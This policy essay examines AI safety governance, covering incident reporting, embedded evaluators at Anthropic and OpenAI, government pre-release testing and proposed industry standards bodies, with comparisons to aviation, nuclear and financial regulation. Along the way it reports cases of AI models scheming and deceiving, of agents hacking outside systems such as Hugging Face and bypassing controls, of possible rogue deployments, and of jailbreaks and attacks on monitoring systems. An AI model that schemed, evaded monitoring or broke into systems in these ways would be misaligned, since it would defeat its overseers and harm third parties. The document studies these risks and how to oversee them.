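Companies can ask the Justice Department in advance whether it would challenge a plan, but a favourable reply does not stop private parties or state governments from suing. The two federal agencies also withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024, leaving companies with less official guidance. In 2026 Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff proposed an exemption for AI companies that share information about loss of control, cyber and biological threats, or Chinese attempts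 to extract their data. A person familiar with the matter told Bloomberg in September that the proposal had become part of the annual defence bill, as Claims Journal reported. The exemption would reassure cautious lawyers, but it covers exchanges that were already among the least risky. To agree on a delay, developers would need a wider exemption or a law that imposed the delay on all of them, perhaps through a standards authority of the kind that Hassabis proposes.

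### Why pilots confess their mistakes

Lehane cited airlines as proof that rivals can help one another with safety. Airlines learned to do so after a TWA airliner approaching Washington in December 1974 descended too early and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misread the same approach and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's.

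The Federal Aviation Administration responded with a programme for reporting near misses, but pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences. So in 1976 it put NASA in charge of the reports. NASA cannot punish pilots, and it removes names before passing anything on. A pilot who unintentionally breaks a rule and reports it within ten days can generally avoid a fine or suspension, unless the report involves a crime or an actual accident. Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and others now send in more than 100,000 reports a year, and NASA publishes them in a database that anyone can search.

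So people reported once they had something to gain by it and little to fear from the recipient. Only some of these conditions exist in AI. California's SB 53 exempts the incident reports it requires from public-records requests and protects some employees who raise concerns, but it does not shield a company that comes forward from penalties or lawsuits. Companies in the Frontier Model Forum share information with their competitors. In May, the Frontier Model Forum (2026) called for clearer protections for those who share information.

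Anonymity would also work less well for AI. There are so many flights that an unnamed report could come from almost any crew, but an unnamed report of the break-in at Hugging Face would have left only a handful of suspects. A system for AI would have to rely more on immunity, which is harder to justify for a company worth a trillion dollars than for a tired pilot. The system could copy the limits used in aviation. Employees who report a near miss would be safe from dismissal and lawsuits, and regulators could not use the report to fine the company, but the company would remain liable for any actual harm.

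## Outside experts inside AI companies

Even a well-designed reporting system relies on people to report their own mistakes. An outside expert with access to a company's models and records can look for problems without waiting for those reports. How much this helps depends on what the expert may see, whether they may publish it, who pays them, and whether they can stop anything.

| Arrangement | What the expert may see | Right to publish | Who pays |
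|---|---|---|---|
| Company advisory board | What the company presents | Set by the company | The company, if anyone |
| Government testing institute | Models that developers submit | Yes, without the developer's secrets | Taxpayers |
| OpenAI's outside testers, 2025 | Early versions of models, some without safeguards | Only with OpenAI's approval | OpenAI offers payment |
| METR at Anthropic, 2026 | Roughly what an employee sees | Yes, apart from redactions | METR's donors |
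| OpenAI's assessors, 2026 | What an agreed task requires | Yes, subject to redactions and delays | Varies, but METR and Transluce take no fee |

None of these experts can stop a release. They have to persuade someone who can.

### Advisory boards

Google announced a council of eight outside advisers on AI ethics on March 26, 2019, and abolished it on April 4, before its first meeting. One was Kay Coles James, president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. More than 2,000 Google employees signed a petition to remove her, accusing her of hostility to transgender people and immigrants. Critics also objected to another member, Dyan Gibbens, the head of a drone company, less than a year after the protests over Project Maven. A third, the privacy researcher Alessandro Acquisti, withdrew within days. Google then said the council could not work as intended "in the current environment".

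The council had little to fight over except its membership. Google had picked the members, planned four meetings for the year and given them no say over any product. A seat was mainly a mark of Google's respect, and the petitioners did not want James to have it. If the council had been able to examine products and publish its findings, Google would have had a better argument for including people who disagreed with one another.

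An earlier panel had stronger powers but was still shut down. In 2016 DeepMind's health business, which handled British hospital records, appointed unpaid reviewers, gave them a budget to hire their own investigators and let them publish a yearly report. The reviewers published two reports before Google took over the business in late 2018 and disbanded the panel.

Advisers can still have some influence by threatening to leave. Axon, which makes Tasers and police body cameras, accepted its ethics board's advice in 2019 not to put face recognition on the cameras. Three years later, a majority of the board voted against a trial of drones armed with Tasers. After a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers in Uvalde, Texas, Axon announced a plan to put such drones in schools anyway. Nine board members resigned, and Axon put the project on hold. But advisers lose this influence once they resign,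 and the company can then appoint more agreeable ones.

### Government testing before release

Government institutes do not depend on a developer for their existence. The two main ones are Britain's AI Security Institute and the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Under their earlier names, US AISI and UK AISI (2024) jointly tested an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet before Anthropic released it. Each separately tested the model's safeguards and its abilities in biology, cyberattacks and software development. The American testers used publicly known jailbreaks to get past the built-in safeguards in most cases. Anthropic released the model on October 22, and the institutes published their report on November 19.

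The government reviews under President Trump's executive order of June 2026 are voluntary. They suit careful developers, who get free tests from people with security clearances, but a developer that expects a bad result can decline.

Testing just before release also comes late. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that a model can do damage inside a company long before customers get it, and that testing the final version could not have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face break-in. Much of the risk depends on how the company monitors its models and responds to warnings, which testers cannot judge from the model alone. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025) that it had given outside testers early versions of its o3 model as well as the final candidates. Early access helps with the timing but does not show testers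 how the company monitors its models.

### METR's team at Anthropic

Embedded evaluators, who have nearly the same access as employees, are meant to fill these gaps. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced such access for a team from METR. The team's six members received company equipment, workspace and the use of internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). METR publishes its own risk assessments, and Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) emphasised that Anthropic cannot veto them. Anthropic can, however, require narrow redactions, which METR may disclose.

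These terms followed a dispute over publication. In September, Amodei had promised that evaluators could publish key findings "without editorial control". Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026), which appeared two days before Anthropic's announcement, reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over publication and feared that evaluators would carry secrets to rivals. One measure under discussion was having company employees watch the evaluators work. A person who knew about earlier negotiations told Reuters that the information a company most wants to protect can be the information needed to judge a model's risk.

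Anthropic says evaluators should not own shares in the company they examine or depend on it financially. METR comes close to meeting this standard. METR says it is funded by donations and accepts no money from AI companies, though it uses their models extensively for free.

Anthropic has a different arrangement with the consulting firm Accenture. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for embedded evaluation. As Stanciuc's *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026) notes, Anthropic will pay Accenture but said in the same announcement that pooled or government funding would be better. Accenture is too large to depend on Anthropic's fees, but it earns money by helping businesses use Claude, so bad news about Claude could hurt its sales. Anthropic's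 other evaluators get less access than METR does and have more limited rights to publish.

### Four groups at OpenAI

OpenAI's agreements of November 2026 are narrower. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* gives each of four groups a defined task:

| Group | Task | Size or length |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Find out whether models work covertly against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people, four months |
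| METR | Look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, then probably test its monitoring | Two assessments planned |
| Transluce | Judge the scope and quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks from early December |
| Goodfire | Study the inner workings of models to find faults during training | Continuing collaboration |

Depending on the task, assessors may see source code, training data, monitoring systems and versions of a model saved during training, and talk to the researchers. METR sets its own priorities within the chosen training run. Goodfire works mainly for OpenAI's researchers, who will use its findings to make improvements. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks this arrangement looks much like contract work.

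All four groups can publish, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays. Under its agreement with Apollo Research, OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may then explain how the missing material affects its conclusions. Apollo can publish what an employee says only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may report the refusal. If an employee tells Apollo about a neglected warning and no document supports the account, the report may therefore show only that OpenAI refused to confirm something.

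Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out its terms in the most detail. Transluce's staff, each approved in advance by OpenAI, will examine a handful of models, including at least one that only OpenAI uses, and can read the models' unedited reasoning. Transluce can ask for more access during the pilot, and will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. It cannot publish results about models used only inside OpenAI, so it could not tell the public if it found one trying to escape.

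Transluce will give its complete, unredacted findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and can take disputes to it. OpenAI has authorized that committee to delay a release. Of the 2026 arrangements, this one comes closest to giving outside experts the power to stop a release, though the decision remains with the company's own board.

Transluce says its access is not comparable to the employee-level access Altman promised in September. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also found the programme much more restrictive than the promise. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling a different pledge, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, whose signatories promised to work with outside evaluators or auditors. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026)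 calls its project a pilot "towards" embedded evaluation, which seems accurate.

The new terms are still better than those of a year earlier. *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (OpenAI, 2025) includes extracts from the company's contracts with testers. Testers had to submit any publication to OpenAI for written approval, and the outputs of unreleased models counted as confidential. OpenAI offered to pay all its testers regardless of what they found, and some declined.

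### What outside findings have changed

The clearest effects have been on safeguards. In September 2025 OpenAI said that CAISI had found two unknown security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a system that operates a computer for its user. An attacker who combined them could have taken control about half the time. OpenAI fixed them within one business day. The British institute sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports of weaknesses in its safeguards against biological misuse, and several led to fixes. The same month, Anthropic said that government testers had found a jailbreak so serious that it restructured part of its defences.

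The best-known finding about a release came in 2025, when Apollo Research tested an early version of Claude Opus 4. Apollo found that the model schemed and deceived unusually often, and advised Anthropic not to deploy it, even internally. Anthropic trained the model further and released it that May. But Anthropic said its own staff had already found much the same problem, so Apollo may only have confirmed that the fix was needed.

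Outside reviewers have also improved the tests. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download and alter, it trained a version to be as dangerous as possible to estimate what a malicious user could achieve. OpenAI says it changed this procedure in response to outside experts' comments. METR (2026) found in May that a section of an Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about the danger of AI automating research. METR expected Anthropic to revise the public version. The report covered Claude Opus 4.6, which was already on sale.

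Some findings have no published result. METR's *Updates* describes two three-week exercises in 2026 in which outsiders attacked the systems that Anthropic and OpenAI use to monitor their AI agents, and found new vulnerabilities both times. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* concluded more broadly that agents inside the leading companies could plausibly start small "rogue deployments", running without human knowledge or permission. METR published the report in May, and OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face that summer.

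Few cases of influence are documented, and most involve repairs that required little of the developer. No documented case involves a frontier developer cancelling a model because of an outsider's finding. Companies have little reason to publicise advice they ignored, and some changes they made in response to advice may also go unreported, so outsiders could have more or less influence than the public record suggests.

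### Social scientists in the laboratory

Laboratories in other sciences have hosted outsiders for longer than AI companies have. Erik Fisher, who studies science policy at Arizona State University, spent nearly three years in the 2000s as a researcher in a nanotechnology laboratory at the University of Colorado. Fisher wanted to know whether someone trained in the humanities could affect the decisions engineers make after a project is funded but before it has a product.

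Fisher met the engineers regularly to discuss a decision they were facing. He asked what they were choosing between, what mattered to the choice, what other options they had and what might follow from each, but he did not tell them what to do. From 2009 a larger project, Socio-Technical Integration Research, sent ten doctoral students to try the method in 20 laboratories on three continents. Each visit lasted about twelve weeks.

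The visitors reported that some researchers chose different materials, improved their safety practices or designed better experiments after these conversations. The changes were small, and the evidence comes largely from the visitors themselves, who worked in laboratories that had agreed to host them. The published accounts do not describe anyone abandoning a line of research. Still, the method can influence decisions early. If a visitor asked an AI engineer why a training run rewards a certain behaviour, the engineer could change the reward that afternoon, rather than read criticism of it in an assessment published months later.

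Bringing in outside experts works less well when they and their hosts want different things. The anthropologist Paul Rabinow helped lead a programme on the social side of synthetic biology at an American research centre from 2006. Rabinow wanted a say in the biologists' work, while they complained that his team produced little of practical use. He lost control of the programme after about four years.

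A developer probably needs both kinds of embedded expert, and needs them to be different people. A visitor like Fisher needs the engineers' trust and improves their work from within, much as Goodfire proposes to do at OpenAI. An evaluator who may publish a damning report can expect more guarded conversations.

### The genome project's ethics programme

When James Watson took charge of genome research at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) in 1988, he announced that part of the budget would pay for research on its ethical, legal and social implications. The programme began in 1990 with about 3% of NIH's genome budget. The share soon rose to 5%, and Congress later made that the legal minimum, so critics could receive funding even if genome scientists disliked their conclusions.

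The programme's main effect was on law. In 1995 its advisers recommended barring health insurers from using genetic information against people. Congress adopted part of this for group health plans the next year. In 2008 the Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act extended the protection to individual health insurance and to employment. The act came five years after the human genome was completed, and it still did not cover life or disability insurance.

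The programme had a smaller effect on the project itself. Concerns about the privacy of DNA donors led to new rules in 1996, and laboratories recruited anonymous volunteers who had given proper consent. The ethicists could help write the consent forms, but they did not do the sequencing. One form said the organisers expected no donor to supply more than about 10% of the final sequence, but one man supplied about 70%.

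The researchers also depended on the agency they advised. Lori Andrews, a lawyer who chaired the programme's advisory group, resigned in 1996, complaining that the group lacked independence. Officials then reorganised it. Guaranteed funding protected the research but did not give the researchers authority over the project.

### Dependence on the host

An evaluator who offends a developer may not be invited back. METR has been unusually frank about this. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to internal models for its Frontier Risk Report. Until a company approved the use of its private information, it could withdraw without the public knowing. If one had withdrawn after a bad result, the report would have covered the other three without mentioning it. METR also left out some unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, and avoided inviting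 comparisons between the companies. It said its need for good relationships had influenced these choices, but it stood by its conclusions.

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that its building also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would have to withdraw from an audit, that METR has too few people, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. The last point is hard to dispute. The ties have not prevented METR from criticising Anthropic's risk report, though they might still affect which criticisms it considers worth making.

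Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the government supervisors who work inside large banks. There are far more of those supervisors than embedded evaluators, and they can still fail. In 2012 the main regulator of American national banks had about 65 examiners at JPMorgan Chase, but they did not stop a set of trades that lost the bank more than $6 billion. Bank examiners have two advantages over METR. Their salaries come from fees charged to all banks, so no single bank can cut off their pay, and the agency that employs them can order a bank to change its conduct.

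### Too few specialists

According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR spent eleven weeks studying how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. It used the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people and held about fifteen interviews. That is roughly half a year's work by one person, a small effort for one of the most important questions about one of the most advanced developers.

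Few other people could do this work. METR lists 25 technical staff, and teams of six at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta would occupy 24 of them. The developers may also make the shortage worse. According to Reuters, one proposal would stop evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. This would protect secrets, but it would also prevent an experienced evaluator from noticing that two companies had made the same mistake.

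The supply of specialists may matter more than money. METR secured about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026. That is a lot for a non-profit of its size, but Anthropic and Accenture together plan to invest at least $400 million a year. If Accenture hires many of the available specialists, more of them will work for an evaluator that a developer pays. A fund that all the developers paid into, with someone else choosing the evaluators, would avoid this.

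### Evidence that others cannot check

On November 27, Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons committee on business and science, asked Anthropic for an unredacted copy of METR's November report. Pip White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, refused on December 4 because the redacted material was commercially sensitive. White broadly agreed with METR's conclusions and accepted that the redactions make it "hard for others to verify METR's work".

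Byrne (2026) replied the same day and asked for a confidential copy by December 11. He wrote that commercial sensitivity is a reason not to publish the report but does not rule out showing it to a parliamentary committee. He added that the refusal reinforced concerns that companies put competition ahead of public safety.

Byrne's distinction is sound. Bank examination reports are confidential too, and the public tolerates this because the regulator who reads them can act. Anthropic shows its evidence to METR, which cannot act on it, but not to the legislators who could. Letting a small group of officials or legislators read it under a legal duty of secrecy could reduce the problem without helping Anthropic's rivals. Leaks would remain possible, but Anthropic already takes that risk with METR's staff and its own.

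### Doctors, weapons scientists and auditors

Most embedded evaluators are specialists in AI, but many of the harms they worry about fall within other fields. For ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, OpenAI asked biologists to work through dangerous scenarios they devised themselves, using a version of the model that refused nothing. The biologists then judged how much its advice would help a novice compared with an expert like themselves. A standard list of test questions could miss a practical hint that an experienced biologist would recognise.

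Anthropic's staff cannot legally learn enough about nuclear weapons to tell every harmless question from a dangerous one, because some of the necessary knowledge is secret. The US National Nuclear Security Administration helped Anthropic build a filter that automatically separates harmless conversations about nuclear topics from dangerous ones. The filter sorted conversations correctly 96% of the time in early tests, and Anthropic was using it on Claude by August 2025.

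Doctors have probably had the widest effect on ordinary users. In October 2025, two months after a couple sued OpenAI over their son's suicide, the company said that more than 170 clinicians had helped it change how ChatGPT responds to people in distress. By OpenAI's measure, unsatisfactory answers fell by 65–80%. Clinicians who rated the same answers agreed with one another only 71–77% of the time, so a company could easily get different advice from different psychiatrists. OpenAI also has a council of outside experts on well-being, but the company makes the decisions.

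Lawyers, auditors and accident investigators could also be useful. As Apollo Research points out, much of the risk depends on a company's procedures, so evaluators have to find out whether staff followed a rule, who ignored an alarm and what a promise in a safety policy requires. An auditor may be at least as good at this as an AI researcher, and has probably had more practice interviewing employees whose managers want them to say little.

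## Industry bodies that set and enforce safety standards

An auditor can check a developer only against a written standard, and a bad result changes nothing unless someone acts on it. In some industries, a self-regulatory organisation writes the standard and punishes members who break it. The industry funds this body, and the government sometimes supervises it. American stockbrokers have had one since 1939, and in 2026 three leading AI developers began planning their own.

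### Hassabis's proposal

In July 2026 Hassabis proposed a body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which brokers fund and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, supervises. In outline, the plan that Hassabis describes would work like this:

1. The United States sets up a standards body under federal oversight. Its board includes independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers, who let anyone download their models. Most of the money comes from industry, so that the body can afford leading specialists and large amounts of computing power.
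2. The body chooses a set of benchmarks and a threshold score for each. A model that meets the thresholds counts as "Frontier-class", whatever its country of origin and whether or not people can download it. Other models are exempt.
3. Companies voluntarily submit frontier models for review up to 30 days before release. Testers look for dangerous abilities in cybersecurity and biology, signs of deception and attempts to get round safeguards.
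4. The body updates its tests, perhaps every quarter at first, and eventually writes secret ones so that companies cannot train their models to pass.
5. Once the procedure has proved effective, a frontier model must pass before its developer can release it in the United States.
6. If the danger becomes serious enough, the body tightens the rules further and may coordinate a slowdown among the developers.

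Hassabis does not say who would decide whether the tests had proved effective or whether a slowdown was necessary. Thirty days is also short, given that METR needed eleven weeks to study one question at one company. A review just before release would have come too late to prevent the break-in at Hugging Face.

The Singapore group estimated that downloadable models are three to twelve months behind the best closed ones, so if the benchmark thresholds stay fixed, the body will soon have to test models from many smaller developers. Raising the thresholds as the best models improve would avoid this, but then a model as dangerous as one that needed testing last year would no longer require it this year.

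Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, support the general idea but want different terms. Developers now grant evaluators access one release at a time and can refuse the next request. Nguyen and colleagues would have each company commit to both funding and access in one multiyear agreement, so that it could not quietly withdraw either. They would extend that access to models a company uses only internally. They also think the science of testing is too immature for a simple pass mark, so they would have the body certify a company's procedures and continuous monitoring, and admit that its early findings are provisional. A body with early access to every leading model would also be one of the world's most attractive targets for spies.

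### Amodei's aviation-style regulator

Amodei would give a government agency the power to block models from its first day, whereas under Hassabis's plan companies could at first refuse the tests. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* compares Amodei's plan to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which must certify an airliner's design before the plane can carry passengers. Altman has proposed an international forum led by the United States.

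The US government was already holding back models without such a law. According to Axios, officials intervened twice in the summer of 2026 because they feared cyberattacks, first over Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models and then over OpenAI's GPT-5.6. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation complains in *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* that the administration regularly prevents releases on "unspecified criteria". Published rules would help companies prepare for tests and make it harder for officials to favour one company over another.

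A government regulator would still depend on the industry's knowledge. The FAA lets manufacturers' employees do much of the certification work on its behalf. Boeing's employees did this work for the 737 MAX, and two crashes of the plane in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people. The FAA usually has years to certify a new airliner, while AI developers release new models every few months.

Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, objects to any regulator that answers to the White House. In *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, Gadinis (2026) points to *Trump v. Slaughter*, a Supreme Court decision in June that left the president in control of every federal agency except the Federal Reserve. A president who wanted faster AI development, or disliked a particular developer, could dismiss a regulator who disagreed. Gadinis would prefer that an independent board write standards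 and outside auditors check them. But his objection applies to Hassabis's plan too, because the SEC or any other federal supervisor would also answer to the president.

### The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI

OpenAI said on September 15 that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body based on Hassabis's idea, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Most of what the public knows about the plan comes from unnamed sources cited in The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. They said the companies wanted to start the body by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, without government oversight.

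*Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the authority's name is tentative and that a working group had considered several well-known people for chief executive. According to later reports that Stan summarises, the authority would set standards for testing models before release and for reporting incidents, and would certify outside auditors. None of the reports explains what it could do to a member that failed a test. The companies had not announced a launch by early December.

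According to the same unnamed sources, the companies had originally wanted federal oversight, but a draft executive order did not win enough support inside the Trump administration. Without a law behind it, the authority could not keep an untested model off the market, and a member that disliked a ruling could leave. If three companies shared the costs equally, one departure would remove a third of the budget. Competition law would also make it risky for the authority to organise a slowdown.

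### The White House accord of September 2026

On September 29, President Trump and representatives of six companies signed a short safety pledge at the White House. Trump published it as the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, but the document is titled "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", according to Tom's Hardware's *Top AI tech executives promise to ‘self-police’ AI development*. "Super intelligence" here means AI. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced an order that day replacing "AI" with "super intelligence" in federal use.

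The signatories were Amodei for Anthropic, Sundar Pichai for Google, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for the chipmaker Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out the four layers of control that companies training and deploying frontier models "should" establish:

- **Internal controls.** The company monitors its models' abilities and alignment during training and use, especially in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and makes sure that they do not hack into other systems.
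- **An internal checking team.** Its members confirm that the controls work and that the company fixes any faults.
- **An outside auditor or evaluator.** This person or firm assesses the controls independently.
- **A committee of independent directors.** The committee receives reports from everyone else and makes sure that the company fixes what they find.

None of the four layers sets a level of danger at which a company must withhold a model. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but Duball found no enforcement mechanism (*White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). Trump also told reporters that it was very hard for outsiders to "get into these models", which the outside auditor would have to do.

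Many of the measures were not new. Deutscher (2026), in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*, notes that leading developers already had controls of this kind and that the model behind the Hugging Face break-in had bypassed one of them. On the day of the signing, the *New York Times* reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. A checking team cannot prevent this if executives can ignore it, so the directors' committee may be the most important measure. However, the accord does not require the committee to tell anyone outside the company what it learns.

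Amodei and Zuckerberg both called the accord "a start". Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, contrasts Amodei's caution with the reaction of David Sacks, who treated the problem as largely solved. Londono (2026), writing for the libertarian Cato Institute in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, welcomed the accord as a step towards self-regulation but thought it left other questions open.

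The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards, and the text allows the measures to be made law later. On October 4 Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. It includes the vice president and the treasury secretary, according to *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026). The accord was probably not the main reason for OpenAI's outside assessments in November, since Altman had promised outside evaluators before the signing.

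### How companies kept earlier promises

The White House had collected similar promises before. Seven companies signed voluntary commitments in July 2023, eight more that September, and Apple in 2024. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored each of the sixteen on public evidence that it had kept its promises. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, but the average was a little over half. Companies did worst at protecting model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft, with an average of 17% and eleven companies scoring zero.

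A zero may mean that a company keeps its defences secret rather than that they are weak, since few companies describe them in public. But a promise does little to reassure rivals if nobody can check it.

Later promises have a mixed record as well. At the Seoul summit in 2024, Musk's xAI promised to publish a safety framework, but it missed its own deadline of May 2025 and published the final version that August. Sixty British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking its Seoul promises by releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before it published safety information about the model. Google disputed the accusation. In December 2025 the Future of Life Institute gave no developer an overall safety grade above C+.

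A company can also change its promise. In 2023 Anthropic pledged not to train more capable models unless it had adequate safeguards, but it dropped that condition in February 2026. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, said it made little sense to stop alone while competitors continued. One would expect this in an assurance game.

Companies sometimes limit the release or use of their AI without a law requiring it. Gadinis points out that in April 2026 Anthropic judged its most capable model too dangerous for general release and limited it to a small group of partners working on cyber defence. It widened access only in July, after the government agreed. Microsoft's internal reviewers have handled more than 1,900 sensitive cases since 2019 and once refused to put real-time face recognition on police body cameras. Both companies kept the right to reverse their decisions.

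### Nuclear operators who inspect one another

The best precedent for strict self-regulation comes from American nuclear power. The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, Pennsylvania, in March 1979 convinced utilities that one badly run plant could ruin the whole industry. By the end of the year they had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), and every company that ran a nuclear plant joined.

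About every two years, INPO sends a team of roughly twenty people to each plant for two weeks to watch the staff work. Some of the inspectors are engineers on loan from other utilities. INPO then grades the plant from 1 (the best) to 5. For many years its president revealed the grades to all the chief executives at a private annual meeting, so those whose plants did poorly had to face their peers. Joseph Rees, who studied INPO in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), thought this embarrassment was a powerful motive to improve.

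Financial incentives strengthened INPO's influence. The utilities' mutual insurer requires INPO membership and has used INPO's grades in setting premiums. Utilities also have a direct financial interest in one another's safety, because federal law makes every reactor's operator share the cost of a serious accident at any other plant, with a maximum of more than $150 million per reactor.

They also have a regulator behind them. INPO criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years, but had little success until the Nuclear Regulatory Commission shut the plant down in March 1987 after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then told the utility's directors that its management had failed, and the top executives left in 1988.

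American reactors averaged about seven unplanned emergency shutdowns each in 1980 and fewer than two by the early 1990s. Their output rose from 56% of the maximum possible in 1980 to 88% in 2000. These improvements can't all be credited to INPO, because the government tightened its rules over the same period. Every plant took part in INPO, so there are no non-members to compare. Both INPO's and the government's inspectors missed damage at Davis-Besse, Ohio, where workers discovered in 2002 that acid had eaten almost through the reactor's steel lid.

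AI developers would find the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) hard to copy. In the 1980s most utilities were regional monopolies, so an engineer inspecting another company's plant was not a competitor, as an OpenAI engineer inspecting Anthropic would be. INPO also keeps its reports secret, and in 1992 a federal appeals court let the government withhold them from the public. As with bank examinations, a public regulator can still read the reports and act on them.

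The insurance would be easier to adapt, though no such insurance pool exists for AI. If every frontier developer had to help pay for a disaster that any one of them caused, Google would have a financial reason to care about xAI's safeguards.

### Chemical companies that graded themselves

In December 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Four years later the American chemical manufacturers' association adopted Responsible Care, a programme of codes on pollution, accidents and transport. Every member had to take part, but members assessed their own progress, and those that fell short faced no real penalty.

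*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) compared the plants of companies in the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme with other American chemical plants from 1987 to 1996. It used the toxic emissions that plants must report to the government, weighted by how harmful each substance is. Members did not reduce their emissions faster than non-members, and some evidence suggested they reduced them more slowly. Companies could benefit from the programme's reputation while leaving the expensive improvements to others.

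Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), using data up to 2001, estimated that joining the programme raised a plant's toxic air pollution by about 16% compared with similar plants outside it. But their companion study estimated that joining cut accidents by more than two-thirds. The results may differ because an explosion destroys the company's own plant, whereas pollution mostly harms the neighbours.

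An AI industry body that couldn't penalize its members might produce the same split. Developers would have good reason to adopt shared methods against jailbreaks that embarrass them or thefts that cost them money, but less reason to spend heavily on reducing a small risk of a catastrophe that would mostly harm other people.

The chemical association later made outside certification compulsory. According to the reports, the planned AI authority would use outside auditors from the start, so it would avoid the chemical programme's mistake of not requiring outside checks at first. It could still repeat the programme's other mistake if a bad audit had no consequences.

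### Brokers under a public supervisor

FINRA has much stronger powers than either of those bodies. It took its present form in 2007 and oversees more than 3,000 firms and 600,000 brokers. Firms that sell securities to the public generally have to belong. FINRA can inspect its members, fine them and ban people from the industry, while the SEC approves its rules and hears appeals. Nguyen and colleagues note that public representatives must outnumber industry representatives on its board, but warn that some public members may develop conflicts of interest over time.

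Even this arrangement missed one of the largest frauds in history. FINRA and its predecessor regularly examined Bernard Madoff's brokerage firm, and Madoff had sat on the predecessor's board. The SEC also received repeated warnings. The fraud lasted until Madoff confessed in December 2008, when his clients' statements showed about $65 billion, most of which did not exist. FINRA missed it partly because it had no authority over the investment advice side of the business, where the fraud took place. A body that tested only released AI models would similarly be unable to see problems inside the companies.

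In 2024, a federal appeals court found that FINRA probably could not expel a broker before the SEC had a chance to review the decision, because the Constitution restricts how much government power a private body can use. If a private AI body such as Hassabis's had legal power to ban a model, a public agency would probably need to make the final decision.

| Body | Who checks members | What a failing member risks | Public agency behind it |
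|---|---|---|---|
| INPO | Its staff and engineers from other utilities | Embarrassment, higher insurance premiums | Nuclear Regulatory Commission |
| Responsible Care in the 1990s | Members themselves | Very little | None for the codes |
| FINRA | Its own examiners | Fines, suspension, expulsion | SEC |
| White House accord | Internal teams and an outside auditor | Bad publicity | None |
| Planned AI authority | Reportedly, auditors that it certifies | Undecided | None in the reported plan |

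There are few precedents, but the two backed by a public agency could make members do things they did not want to do. The planned AI authority looks more like Responsible Care, the chemical industry's self-regulation program, with auditors added.

### Capture and the cost to smaller developers

Aidan Gomez, the head of the Canadian developer Cohere, accused the big American companies in September of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He agreed that AI needed guardrails but objected to who would write them. Axios similarly points out that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already have the lawyers, security teams and government contacts that certification requires, while start-ups do not.

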